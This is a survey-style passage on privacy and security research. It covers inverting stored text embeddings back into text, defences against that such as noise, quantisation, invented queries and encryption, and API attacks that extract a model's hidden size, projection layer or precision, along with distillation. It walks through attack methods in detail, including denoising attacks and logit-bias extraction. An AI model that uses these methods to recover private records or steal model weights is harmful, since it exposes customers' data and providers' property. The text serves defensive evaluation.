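On web passages of 32 tokens, ZSInvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 against four embedding models. For one passage, about removing a 45-foot tree for around $450, the attack recovered both numbers but worded the sentence differently. Inverting one embedding took 90 seconds on a single GPU. That is practical for an attacker who wants a few particular records, but a million records would take the same GPU nearly three years, so vec2text is likely to need less computation for a whole database, even including its training.

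Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed public internal emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They showed GPT-4 each original beside its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the embedding model. A single shared fact is enough for a yes, and they report no control in which GPT-4 compared an email with the reconstruction of a different one. Since business emails are often similar, some of the yes answers could be due to guessing. The published examples do contain specific facts, such as a promotion to managing director and the name St. Lucie.

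ALGEN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, is for an attacker who has only a few pairs of texts and embeddings from the target model. Yu and colleagues explain how it works. The attacker first trains a language model to write texts from the embeddings of a model of their own. They then embed the few known texts with that model too, and look for a matrix $W$ that turns the target model's embeddings $E_V$ into their own embeddings $E_A$ as accurately as possible:

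$$\min_W \lVert E_A - E_V W \rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = (E_V^\top E_V)^{-1} E_V^\top E_A$$

Multiplying a stolen embedding by the matrix $W$ gives an approximation that the attacker's language model can decode into text. Fitting $W$ requires far less data than training vec2text because a matrix is much simpler than a language model. An attacker might get the necessary pairs of texts and embeddings by writing to the company, if they can later identify their own messages in the stolen database.

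With ten pairs and embeddings of 1,536 numbers, the formula fails because infinitely many matrices fit the data equally well. LAGO, the method of Yu and colleagues, therefore adds a penalty that favours small entries in $W$, and for attacks across several languages it also makes the matrices of related languages similar. They trained the language model on English and attacked embeddings of six other European languages, with between 10 and 1,000 pairs per language. With the fewest pairs, LAGO improved on ALGEN by 10% to 20% on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Because ROUGE-L gives credit for partial overlap, these gains do not show that anyone recovered complete texts from ten pairs.

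An attacker may have a stolen database of embeddings without knowing which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with vec2vec, which needs neither paired data nor queries to the unknown model. The attacker embeds texts of their choice with a model they control, then trains a translator between these embeddings and the stolen ones.

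Translation is possible without a dictionary because good embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. If one model puts complaints about refunds close to complaints about deliveries and far from recipes, another model probably does too. Training rewards the translator for producing embeddings that a second network can't distinguish from genuine ones, for returning an embedding nearly unchanged after converting it into the other collection and back, and for keeping texts close together if they were close before translation.

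Jha and colleagues tested 20 combinations of openly available embedding models on Wikipedia-based text. They translated one model's embedding of a text and looked for its nearest neighbour among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the neighbour came from the right text more than 90% of the time. Translation was much worse on medical notes, where the nearest neighbour was right for 1% to 60% of notes when the models were built on different underlying networks.

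The researchers then ran ZSInvert on the translated embeddings. For the best combinations, a language model judged that the output revealed something about 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets. The email test used only 50 emails, and the judging has the same weakness as in the ZSInvert study. In a separate test, the attacker named ten of 2,673 diseases for each medical note. Across different underlying networks, at least one was right for 9% to 36% of the notes, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% for an attacker who had the right model. vec2vec therefore reveals some medical information, but much less than an attacker could get by knowing the model.

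The attack also needs a large database. For one pair of models, the nearest neighbour was right 92% of the time with a million stolen embeddings, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. A firm with a small database therefore gets some protection from keeping its choice of model secret, but loses it if the model's name leaks.

### Hidden states and a proof of uniqueness

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token at every layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.

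The theorem covers decoder-only models, which read from left to right, so that each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Write $r(s;\theta_T)$ for the final state at the last token of prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one over the random initial weights,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

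for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The proof has two steps.

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. The model consists of very smooth operations, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights then have no chance of landing on the thin set, just as a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting one exact curve.
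2. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't press a region that has volume onto a thin set, apart from exceptions that themselves have probability zero. A finite number of training steps therefore doesn't create collisions.

The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, the operations inside the network are smooth, and the step size is between 0 and 1. Someone could deliberately break it by giving two words identical embeddings, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same representation.

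They also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states of every token at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second token with the first in place, and so on. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and it recovered all of them. Their own, slower method recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of such prompts, depending on how many candidates it checked. It failed mostly on common words such as articles and prepositions, and rarely on content words.

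This is strong evidence that hidden states are as sensitive as text. It matters to providers that store these states to speed up later requests, or run part of a model on a customer's phone and the rest on a server. It does not prove that anyone can recover text from the embeddings in a vector database.

An embedding model typically averages the states of all tokens into a single list, and different states can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Many embedding models, including GTR, are also not decoder-only, so the theorem does not apply to them. Some newer ones use the last token's state from a decoder-only model and come closer to the theorem's conditions. But even if only one text fits an embedding, SIPIT can't find it without the states of the earlier tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from only the final state to future work.

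The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. In practice, the final state is a list of a few thousand rounded numbers. If a model accepts 100,000 tokens, there are far more possible prompts than possible final states, so some long prompts must share one. Nobody is likely to find such a pair by accident.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of the evidence concerns short texts. Morris and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens, but popular embedding models accept thousands, and many companies embed documents in passages of several hundred. An embedding of 768 numbers can hold at most about 1,600 tokens of arbitrary text. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so more of it fits, but exact recovery must still become impossible beyond some length. ZSInvert's token F1 stayed at about 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, so partial recovery may remain possible at greater lengths.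 It is unknown whether an attack could extract one customer's name from the embedding of a 500-token passage.

The experiments with unknown embedding models covered only openly available ones, and none tested vec2vec on a commercial model. Thieves may seldom need vec2vec in practice because, as Morris and colleagues point out, developers mostly rely on the same few large models. The length of the embeddings narrows the choice further, and a thief who can query the candidate models could run an attack against each and see which gives the highest similarity.

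The largest gap in these experiments is on names and numbers. The best evidence on names comes from a single experiment, which used fake names in 32-token notes embedded with GTR. In those notes, vec2text did worst on specific details, including exact medical terms and an entry with a time of day. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure recovery of names, numbers or other sensitive details, so the two commercial models they tested still have no published recovery rate for the information that most companies delete the text to protect.

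## Protections for stored embeddings and how they have been tested

Access control is the usual protection for stored embeddings, as it is for other data. Researchers have also proposed altering the embeddings themselves to stop a thief from turning them back into text. Several of these defenses looked strong until someone attacked them with a method designed to break them.

### What ordinary database security covers

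A vector database usually limits who can log in or use an API key. It also encrypts data on disk, to protect against someone who steals a drive, and in transit, to protect against someone who intercepts traffic. These protections do not change the embeddings. An ordinary database needs the actual numbers to compare a query with the stored embeddings, so it keeps them unencrypted in memory. A stolen API key or an administrator's account at the hosting firm therefore gives access to decrypted data. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, assume such an attacker, who obtains the embeddings through an insider or a breach at the cloud host.

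The query interface can also expose stored embeddings. Many vector databases return them with the search results if the customer asks. Switching this option off does not protect them if the interface accepts any list of numbers as a query and returns exact scores. Each score is then one linear equation in the embedding's numbers, so 768 well-chosen queries determine an embedding of 768 numbers.

Ordinary security affects how likely a theft is. What a thief could read afterwards depends on the embeddings.

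### Random noise

Morris and colleagues also proposed a simple defence against vec2text. The company adds random noise to each embedding before storing it:

$$\phi_\lambda(x) = \phi(x) + \lambda g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $g$ is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise made vec2text much worse at recovering text from embeddings but barely affected search.

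Noise hurts the attack more than the search because the search measures only how far an embedding points in the direction of the query. If an embedding has 768 numbers and length 1, noise at $\lambda = 0.01$ moves it by about 0.28 in total ($0.01 \times \sqrt{768}$), but typically by only about 0.01 in any single direction. The attack uses all 768 numbers, and its models had not been trained on embeddings displaced in this way.

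Feng and colleagues measured both effects on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, which they cut to 32 tokens each. To recover text from the embeddings, they used the vec2text models that Morris and colleagues had trained on clean GTR embeddings. They measured search quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the recovered text shares with the original.

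| Noise level $\lambda$ | Search quality (NDCG) | Recovered text, BLEU | Recovered text, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 80.2 | 93.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 55.0 | 84.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 5.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 1.5 | 22.0 |

Noise at 0.01 reduced search quality on SciFact by about 5%. Over ten collections, it changed NDCG by between −0.013 and +0.008, a small change for samples of 100 queries. Doubling the noise reduced search quality on SciFact by 15%.

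At $\lambda = 0.01$, vec2text still recovered some words, with ROUGE-1 between 36 and 44 on the ten collections. Common words such as "the" and "of" account for part of that score, but how large a part is unclear without a run on shuffled embeddings.

### An attack built for noise

The attack in these tests did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does. Its attacker can send texts to an embedding service and knows that the noise is Gaussian, but always gets noisy embeddings back. An attacker who doesn't know the noise strength $\lambda$ can estimate it to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the embeddings vary.

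Wang and colleagues explain why simply retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings does not help much. If the stolen embedding and the embedding of a guess carry independent noise, the difference that guides each correction contains noise of length 0.39 instead of 0.28. As the guess improves, the meaningful part of the difference shrinks, but the noise does not. Even a perfect guess no longer gives a similarity of 1, so the attacker cannot use that value to confirm it.

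Their solution is to clean the embeddings first, with a small neural network $h$ that takes a noisy embedding $y$ and estimates the clean one. Normally, training such a network requires clean examples to compare its output with, and this attacker has none. Charles Stein showed in 1981 that for Gaussian noise the expected error can be computed without them:

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\lambda^2 \, \mathrm{div}\, h(y) - d\lambda^2$$

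Here $d$ is the number of entries in the embedding, and the divergence, $\mathrm{div}\, h(y)$, measures how strongly each output number reacts to a change in the matching input number. The first term keeps the output close to the input, and the second penalises a network that copies every small fluctuation. For a network that returns its input unchanged, the divergence is $d$ and the formula gives $d\lambda^2$, the average squared size of the noise left in the output.

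The researchers first trained the network on noisy embeddings, then trained the text-writing model of vec2text on its output. They then trained the two together so that the network learned to preserve the information the writing model needs. Last, they trained the correcting model, using the network to clean both the stolen embedding and the embedding of each guess. The training texts were up to seven million search queries, web passages and forum posts. The table shows the results on similar texts of up to 32 tokens, with $\lambda = 0.01$ in every row but the first.

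| Attack | GTR, BLEU | GTR, token F1 | GTE, BLEU | GTE, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text, no noise | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoising attack | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| ZSInvert | 1.3 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 |

On GTR, the denoising attack recovered more than three quarters of the BLEU score that vec2text reaches without noise. The first version of the denoising network removed only 29% of the squared error from GTR embeddings, but this alone raised BLEU from 19.2 to 36.2. The rest of the gain came from training the network together with the model that generates the text.

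The attack also worked on kinds of text it had not been trained on, although less consistently. BLEU was 48.7 on medical exam questions, compared with 66.9 without noise. It was only 7.9 on news articles, but vec2text scored only 10.2 on those even with clean embeddings. The low scores for ZSInvert are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not report running it on clean embeddings.

Increasing the noise within the range usable for search did not stop the attack. A version trained at $\lambda = 0.01$ still reached a BLEU of 39.7 and a token F1 of 72.0 at $\lambda = 0.02$, the level that reduced search quality by 15% in Feng and colleagues' test. The earlier finding therefore holds only for an attacker who ignores the noise. Noise still makes inversion harder, as BLEU fell from 62.5 to 48.8, but it does not make stored embeddings unreadable. Wang and colleagues did not count exact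 matches or recovered names, so the company's claim about customer names in its support messages remains untested for noisy embeddings.

A real thief might do better than these figures suggest. If the company uses a public model such as GTR and adds the noise itself before storage, the thief can run the same model without noise to get clean examples for training the cleaning network and a clean embedding of every guess. Some wrong guesses, like "Anna's order is late" in the earlier example, have a similarity of 0.999 to the true text. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the stored embedding is closer to such a guess than to the right one only about 1% of the time. A thief who compares thousands of near misses will sometimes pick a wrong one, but the comparison is still useful for the same reason that search still works.

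### Noise aimed at chosen words

Ordinary noise treats all 768 numbers alike. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, try to put the noise where it matters. Their method, SPARSE, starts from a list of words to protect, such as names or diseases. It takes sentences containing these words, makes copies without them, and trains a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart while using as few of the numbers as possible. Each number $i$ gets a sensitivity $m_i$, which is close to zero if the classifier does not need it. SPARSE then draws noise $z$ with probability density proportional to

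$$\exp\left(-\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{m_i + \delta}}\right)$$

The sum makes large noise likely where $m_i$ is large. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise everywhere. The constant $\delta$, 0.000001, avoids division by zero.

The method satisfies a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. Tsai and colleagues describe the limit as comparable to that of ordinary noise up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large. Where $m_i$ is zero, the noise is about a thousandth as strong as where $m_i$ is 1, so the guarantee is almost meaningless for two texts whose embeddings differ mainly in those numbers. The protection depends on the classifier finding every number that encodes the sensitive words.

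The tests measured leakage as the share of sensitive words that appear in the recovered text. They compared SPARSE with two ordinary noise schemes of similar strength. The table shows SPARSE and the better known of the two schemes, Laplace noise. Both collections consist of questions, FiQA about finance and Quora about general topics. All figures are percentages.

| Collection and noise setting | Leakage, Laplace noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Search quality, Laplace noise | Search quality, SPARSE |
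|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA, no noise | 77.4 | 77.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| FiQA, $\epsilon = 20$ | 55.7 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| FiQA, $\epsilon = 10$ | 35.2 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| Quora, no noise | 89.3 | 89.3 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Quora, $\epsilon = 10$ | 57.4 | 33.7 | 70.0 | 82.2 |

On Quora, SPARSE was much better than ordinary noise. On FiQA the gain was small, and reducing leakage to a third lowered search quality by 30%. On STS14, a collection of sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked slightly more than ordinary noise at the three weakest noise settings. In clinical notes at $\epsilon = 10$, it cut the leakage of disease names from 70% to 18%, compared with 23% for Laplace noise.

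SPARSE only partly protects unlisted words that resemble the listed ones. When Tsai and colleagues protected individual weekdays, leakage fell by 76% for the protected day, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated words. A company that listed diseases but not medicines would have weaker protection for the medicines.

The three attacks in these tests predate SPARSE, so none was designed to get past it. The simplest, Song and Raghunathan's word-predicting attack from 2020, recovered 53% of the sensitive words in a collection of sentence pairs without noise, compared with 60% for vec2text. With SPARSE at $\epsilon = 10$, it recovered 30%, compared with 19% for vec2text. Some of the protection measured against vec2text therefore came from vec2text's sensitivity to noise, and an attack that first removes noise from the embeddings might recover still more.

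### Quantisation and secret scaling

*Quantisation* stores each number with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Operators already use it to save memory, so any privacy it brings would be an added benefit. In their replication of vec2text, Seputis and colleagues found that quantisation reduced text recovery, as noise did, and was simpler to apply. The released vec2text models were trained on full-precision embeddings, so this attack was not adapted to quantisation either.

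Quantisation also has a weakness that noise lacks, because the same text always gives the same rounded embedding. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can apply it to the embeddings of the training texts and of every guess, and a correct guess will then match the stolen embedding exactly. An embedding of 768 numbers can still hold 6,144 bits when each number is rounded to 8 bits, and 768 bits when each is rounded to one, while a text of 32 tokens needs about 500. Wang and colleagues did not test their attack on quantised embeddings. Retraining vec2text on rounded embeddings would be the obvious next test, and on the present evidence quantisation should not count as a privacy protection.

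*Secret scaling* multiplies all embeddings and queries by a number that only the customer knows. It costs no search quality, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. The same fact defeats it. If $s$ is the secret and $e$ the embedding, dividing the stored vector by its own length gives

$$\frac{s\,e}{\lVert s\,e \rVert} = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert} \quad \text{for any } s > 0$$

and the secret has vanished. If $s$ could be negative, the thief tries both signs. Feng and colleagues point this out and treat scaling as equivalent to no defence. They ran no experiment, but the algebra leaves little for one to settle. For models that already produce embeddings of length 1, the thief recovers the original exactly.

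### Storing invented queries in place of documents

Feng and colleagues propose SHAQ, which never stores the document's embedding. A language model reads each document and writes ten queries that someone might use to find it. The database stores the embeddings of these queries in random order, with a separate table that links each to its document. A user's search finds the closest generated query and follows its link to the document.

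This protection multiplies the number of stored embeddings by ten. It changed NDCG by between −0.075 and +0.038 on the ten collections. When the researchers ran vec2text on single stored embeddings, ROUGE-1 averaged 27, below the scores for noise.

SHAQ was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker starts from one stored embedding, assumes the nine most similar ones probably come from the same document, inverts all ten, and asks the same language model to piece the document together. ROUGE-1 rose to an average of 34, and to 45 on the worst collection.

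This is better evidence than most defences in this area have, but the same people designed both the defence and the attack, and they made the attacker guess which embeddings belong together. A thief who also stole the linking table, which the database needs to return documents, would not have to guess.

The scores also compare the recovered text with the document, so they can understate the exposure of sensitive details. For example, the message "Anna Schmidt says her parcel never came" might have the invented query "Anna Schmidt missing parcel". An attacker who recovers that query has the customer's name, but ROUGE-1 counts only a partial match. Across the ten collections, between 48% and 80% of a document's tokens appeared somewhere in its invented queries.

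### Encryption that still allows search

Ordinary encryption would hide embeddings completely, but the server could then no longer search them. With *distance-comparison-preserving encryption*, the customer encrypts the stored embeddings and the queries with a secret key, and the server can still determine approximately which of two stored embeddings is closer to a query. The scheme cannot hide this information because the server needs it to return results.

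The basic design multiplies each embedding by a secret factor and adds a random displacement. On the original embedding's scale, the displacement is at most $\beta/4$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. Both the query and the stored embedding are displaced, so the distance between them changes by at most $\beta/2$. The server therefore ranks two stored embeddings correctly whenever their distances from the query differ by more than $\beta$, and may misrank them when the difference is smaller.

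These two steps resemble defences that have failed. A thief can estimate the secret factor from the average length of the stored vectors. At $\beta = 1.6$ the displacement has a length of about 0.4, which over 768 numbers is roughly equivalent to Gaussian noise with $\lambda = 0.014$. Wang and colleagues' attack still scored a BLEU of 46.3 on GTR at $\lambda = 0.015$. They did not attack encrypted embeddings, and an implementation may add steps that make the attack harder, such as secretly reordering the numbers. But a provider who claims that this encryption stops inversion should have tested it against such an attack.

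The server can also learn something without inverting embeddings. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that cannot read any text, embedding or query, and sees only the identifiers of the records it returns. The identifiers may be meaningless, but the server can recognise them when they come up again. Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate, three widely used vector databases, all return such identifiers with their results.

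Searches return similar records, so records that often appear together are probably about the same topic. For each pair of records, the attack divides the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If two queries returned records 1 and 2 together and a third returned only record 2, the pair scores 2/3. The attack then groups records whose pairs have high scores.

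The groups are unlabelled, so the attacker needs outside knowledge, which always includes the list of categories. In one version the attacker also knows roughly how common each category is, for example from public health statistics, and matches groups to categories by size. In the other, the attacker knows the category of 1% of the records and spreads these labels to neighbouring records. Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. The table shows the percentage of records the attacks categorised correctly.

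| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the most common | Known proportions | 1% known labels | 1% known labels, encrypted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 21 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 27.8 | 27.1 |

The last column comes from Quiver, a vector database that supports distance-comparison-preserving encryption, at $\beta = 1.6$. At that strength, searches found only 69% to 77% of the records they should have returned, but the attack's success fell by less than one percentage point. Strengthening this kind of encryption damages search well before it hides the groups.

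The attack works poorly when the attacker knows only the category proportions. On two of the four collections, it did worse than always guessing the most common category, and on AG News its accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Assuming that the attacker knows some of the labels is a much stronger assumption. One per cent of the AG News collection is about 520 records, though the attacker still reached 81.6% accuracy with 0.1%. An attacker might get such labels from a public catalogue that uses the same identifiers, but a company's private support messages would rarely have one.

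The attack recovers categories but never text. It contradicts the claim that the host learns nothing about the contents, but not a claim that nobody can read a customer's name. If the company with the support messages wants to hide which customers mentioned an illness, encrypted search of this kind may not be enough.

Giving records fixed false names does not help, since the server only needs to recognise a record when it reappears. Changing the false names regularly would weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by assuming that the server could not link records across windows of 50 to 500 queries, but did not build a system that prevents such linking.

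Other schemes hide which records a query fetches. In *private information retrieval*, the server's computation looks the same whichever record the client wants, so the server never sees the pattern that Zhang and colleagues exploit. These schemes need more computing or communication than ordinary search, because skipping unneeded records would reveal which ones the query needs. Several designs exist for searching embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues say their attack doesn't apply to them.

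### Which protections have faced an informed attacker

Knowing about a protection helps an attacker only if they design an attack to get past it, so the table lists the most demanding test of each protection in these studies. The results are on different scales, so they cannot be used to rank the protections.

| Protection | Most demanding test | Did the attacker allow for the protection? | Result |
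|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Denoising attack (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | BLEU 48.8 on GTR, against 62.5 without noise |
| Concept-aware noise | Three older attacks (Tsai and colleagues) | No attack designed for it | 16% to 30% of sensitive words recovered on one collection at $\epsilon = 10$ |
| Quantisation | vec2text trained on full-precision embeddings (Seputis and colleagues) | No | Less text recovered |
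| Secret scaling | Algebraic argument (Feng and colleagues) | Yes | Normalising the vector removes it |
| Invented queries | Regrouping and piecing together (Feng and colleagues) | Yes, in a test by the defence's designers | ROUGE-1 of 21 to 45 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | Analysis of returned identifiers (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, but with no attempt to invert embeddings | 27% to 84% of records correctly categorised with 1% known labels |

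## Measurements of live services

Researchers testing embedding protections applied each protection themselves, so they could compare the recovered text with the original. Production services are harder to measure because researchers use ordinary paid accounts and must infer from the responses what happens on servers they cannot inspect. Often only the provider can confirm their conclusions. These measurements are still the most direct evidence of whether an API hides the model, whether the model leaks training data, and whether customers are isolated from one another.

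### How output scores reveal a model's size

To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final hidden state, a vector of $h$ numbers, by a last matrix of weights, the *projection layer* $W$. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of the openly published LLaMA models have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Providers of closed models usually keep $h$ secret because it gives some indication of the size of the whole model.

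Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a model's token scores reveal $h$, the size of its hidden state. For example, a toy model might have a hidden state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a vocabulary of four tokens with the scores $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $2a-b$. An outsider sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
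|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Fourth | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, because only two numbers vary inside the model. The outsider can conclude that $h$ is 2 without having seen $a$, $b$ or the formulas. In general, if $Q$ holds the scores for many prompts and $H$ holds the hidden states behind them, then

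$$Q = W H \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent rows. With more than $h$ varied prompts, the rank almost always equals $h$.

Rounding errors make every row of a real model's scores look slightly independent of the others, so the researchers looked for the point where the remaining variation drops almost to zero. On five of six open models, this gave the size of the hidden state to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

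No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, for example to steer the output towards a certain format. Together the two features exposed everything, since a large enough bias lifts any token into the top five. If $y_i$ is the log-probability returned for token $i$ with bias $B$, and $y_R$ is that of a reference token without bias, the difference between their original scores is

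$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The part of the softmax that depends on all the other tokens is the same for both and cancels out.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models in early 2024, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct, which makes this measurement more certain than most.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole projection layer |
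|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's text reports that the layer was stolen from all five models, but its results mark the attack as not carried out on the last three, to protect their weights. The well-known cost of under $20 covers ada and babbage.

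Even for those two, the researchers recovered the layer only up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The layer is also a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, it contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below and no immediate practical harm from exposing this one. The result refutes the claim that an API hides all of a model's weights, but an API may still hide the weights in the other layers.

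Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the variation dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th dimensions. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up. OpenAI has not confirmed this guess, so it is much weaker evidence than the figures for ada and babbage.

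### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that since 3 March the bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user dated the change to about 4 March 2024, and another linked it to the research.

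This made the attack take more queries but did not prevent it. A customer who sees only the chosen token can still find out how much bias another token needs to overtake it, and that amount is the gap between their scores. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this approach took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Removing the bias option would have stopped both versions of the attack, but customers use it for legitimate purposes. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also showed that a provider could pad the last layer with random numbers so that the model looks wider than it is.

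Providers have since restricted access further. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), major providers have removed or restricted the bias option, which defeats the 2024 attacks. The paper also presents a method that estimates a model's hidden size, layer count and parameter count with less access than those attacks needed.

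The log probabilities that APIs still return can reveal other details of a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to work out how many bits a model uses for its scores. Softmax shifts all the scores by the same amount, so they searched for a shift that turns the returned values back into numbers that a given format can represent. By this test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

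The bias option can also leak a model's scores when an API returns no log-probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used the rounding errors that occur when a computer adds a bias to a score. They recovered the exact values of two scores from the chosen tokens alone, in at most 52 queries. Earlier methods gave only the differences between scores. They tested this on 11 openly published models, so the result suggests what an API with this option could reveal but is not evidence that any live service does.

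### Imitation through outputs

Even if a provider hides a model's weights well, a competitor may be able to steal the model by *distillation*, which means training a copy on the model's answers.

Embedding models are cheap to imitate because their whole output is a list of numbers that a copy can be trained to match. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copies of one OpenAI model and one Cohere model. The training data cost about $88 and $68 in API fees, respectively, and the total cost stayed under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the copy started from the same kind of network, which could be identified from the tokenizer Cohere had published.

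Language models are harder to copy. Zhou and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation mostly picked up a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. This result may depend on how much data the imitator collects. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

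Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation, and the evidence supports no more than that. Anthropic counted the exchanges and attributed them to the three companies using its own records, and it has a commercial interest in the claim. The count also does not measure how much the three companies' models improved. If the count is accurate, the average account made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

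That low average explains why limits on individual accounts don't help much. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose making additional accounts less useful by linking the random choices a model makes when picking words, so that similar questions from different accounts get related answers. A customer with one account notices no difference, but someone with many accounts collects less varied training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, instead add noise to the scores that an API returns to suspicious accounts. They prove how many repeated queries an attacker needs to average out the noise for one input, but leave open how much effort copying a whole model would take. Both groups experimented on models they ran themselves, and few major APIs still return the scores that *Caliber* protects.

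### Training data in the output

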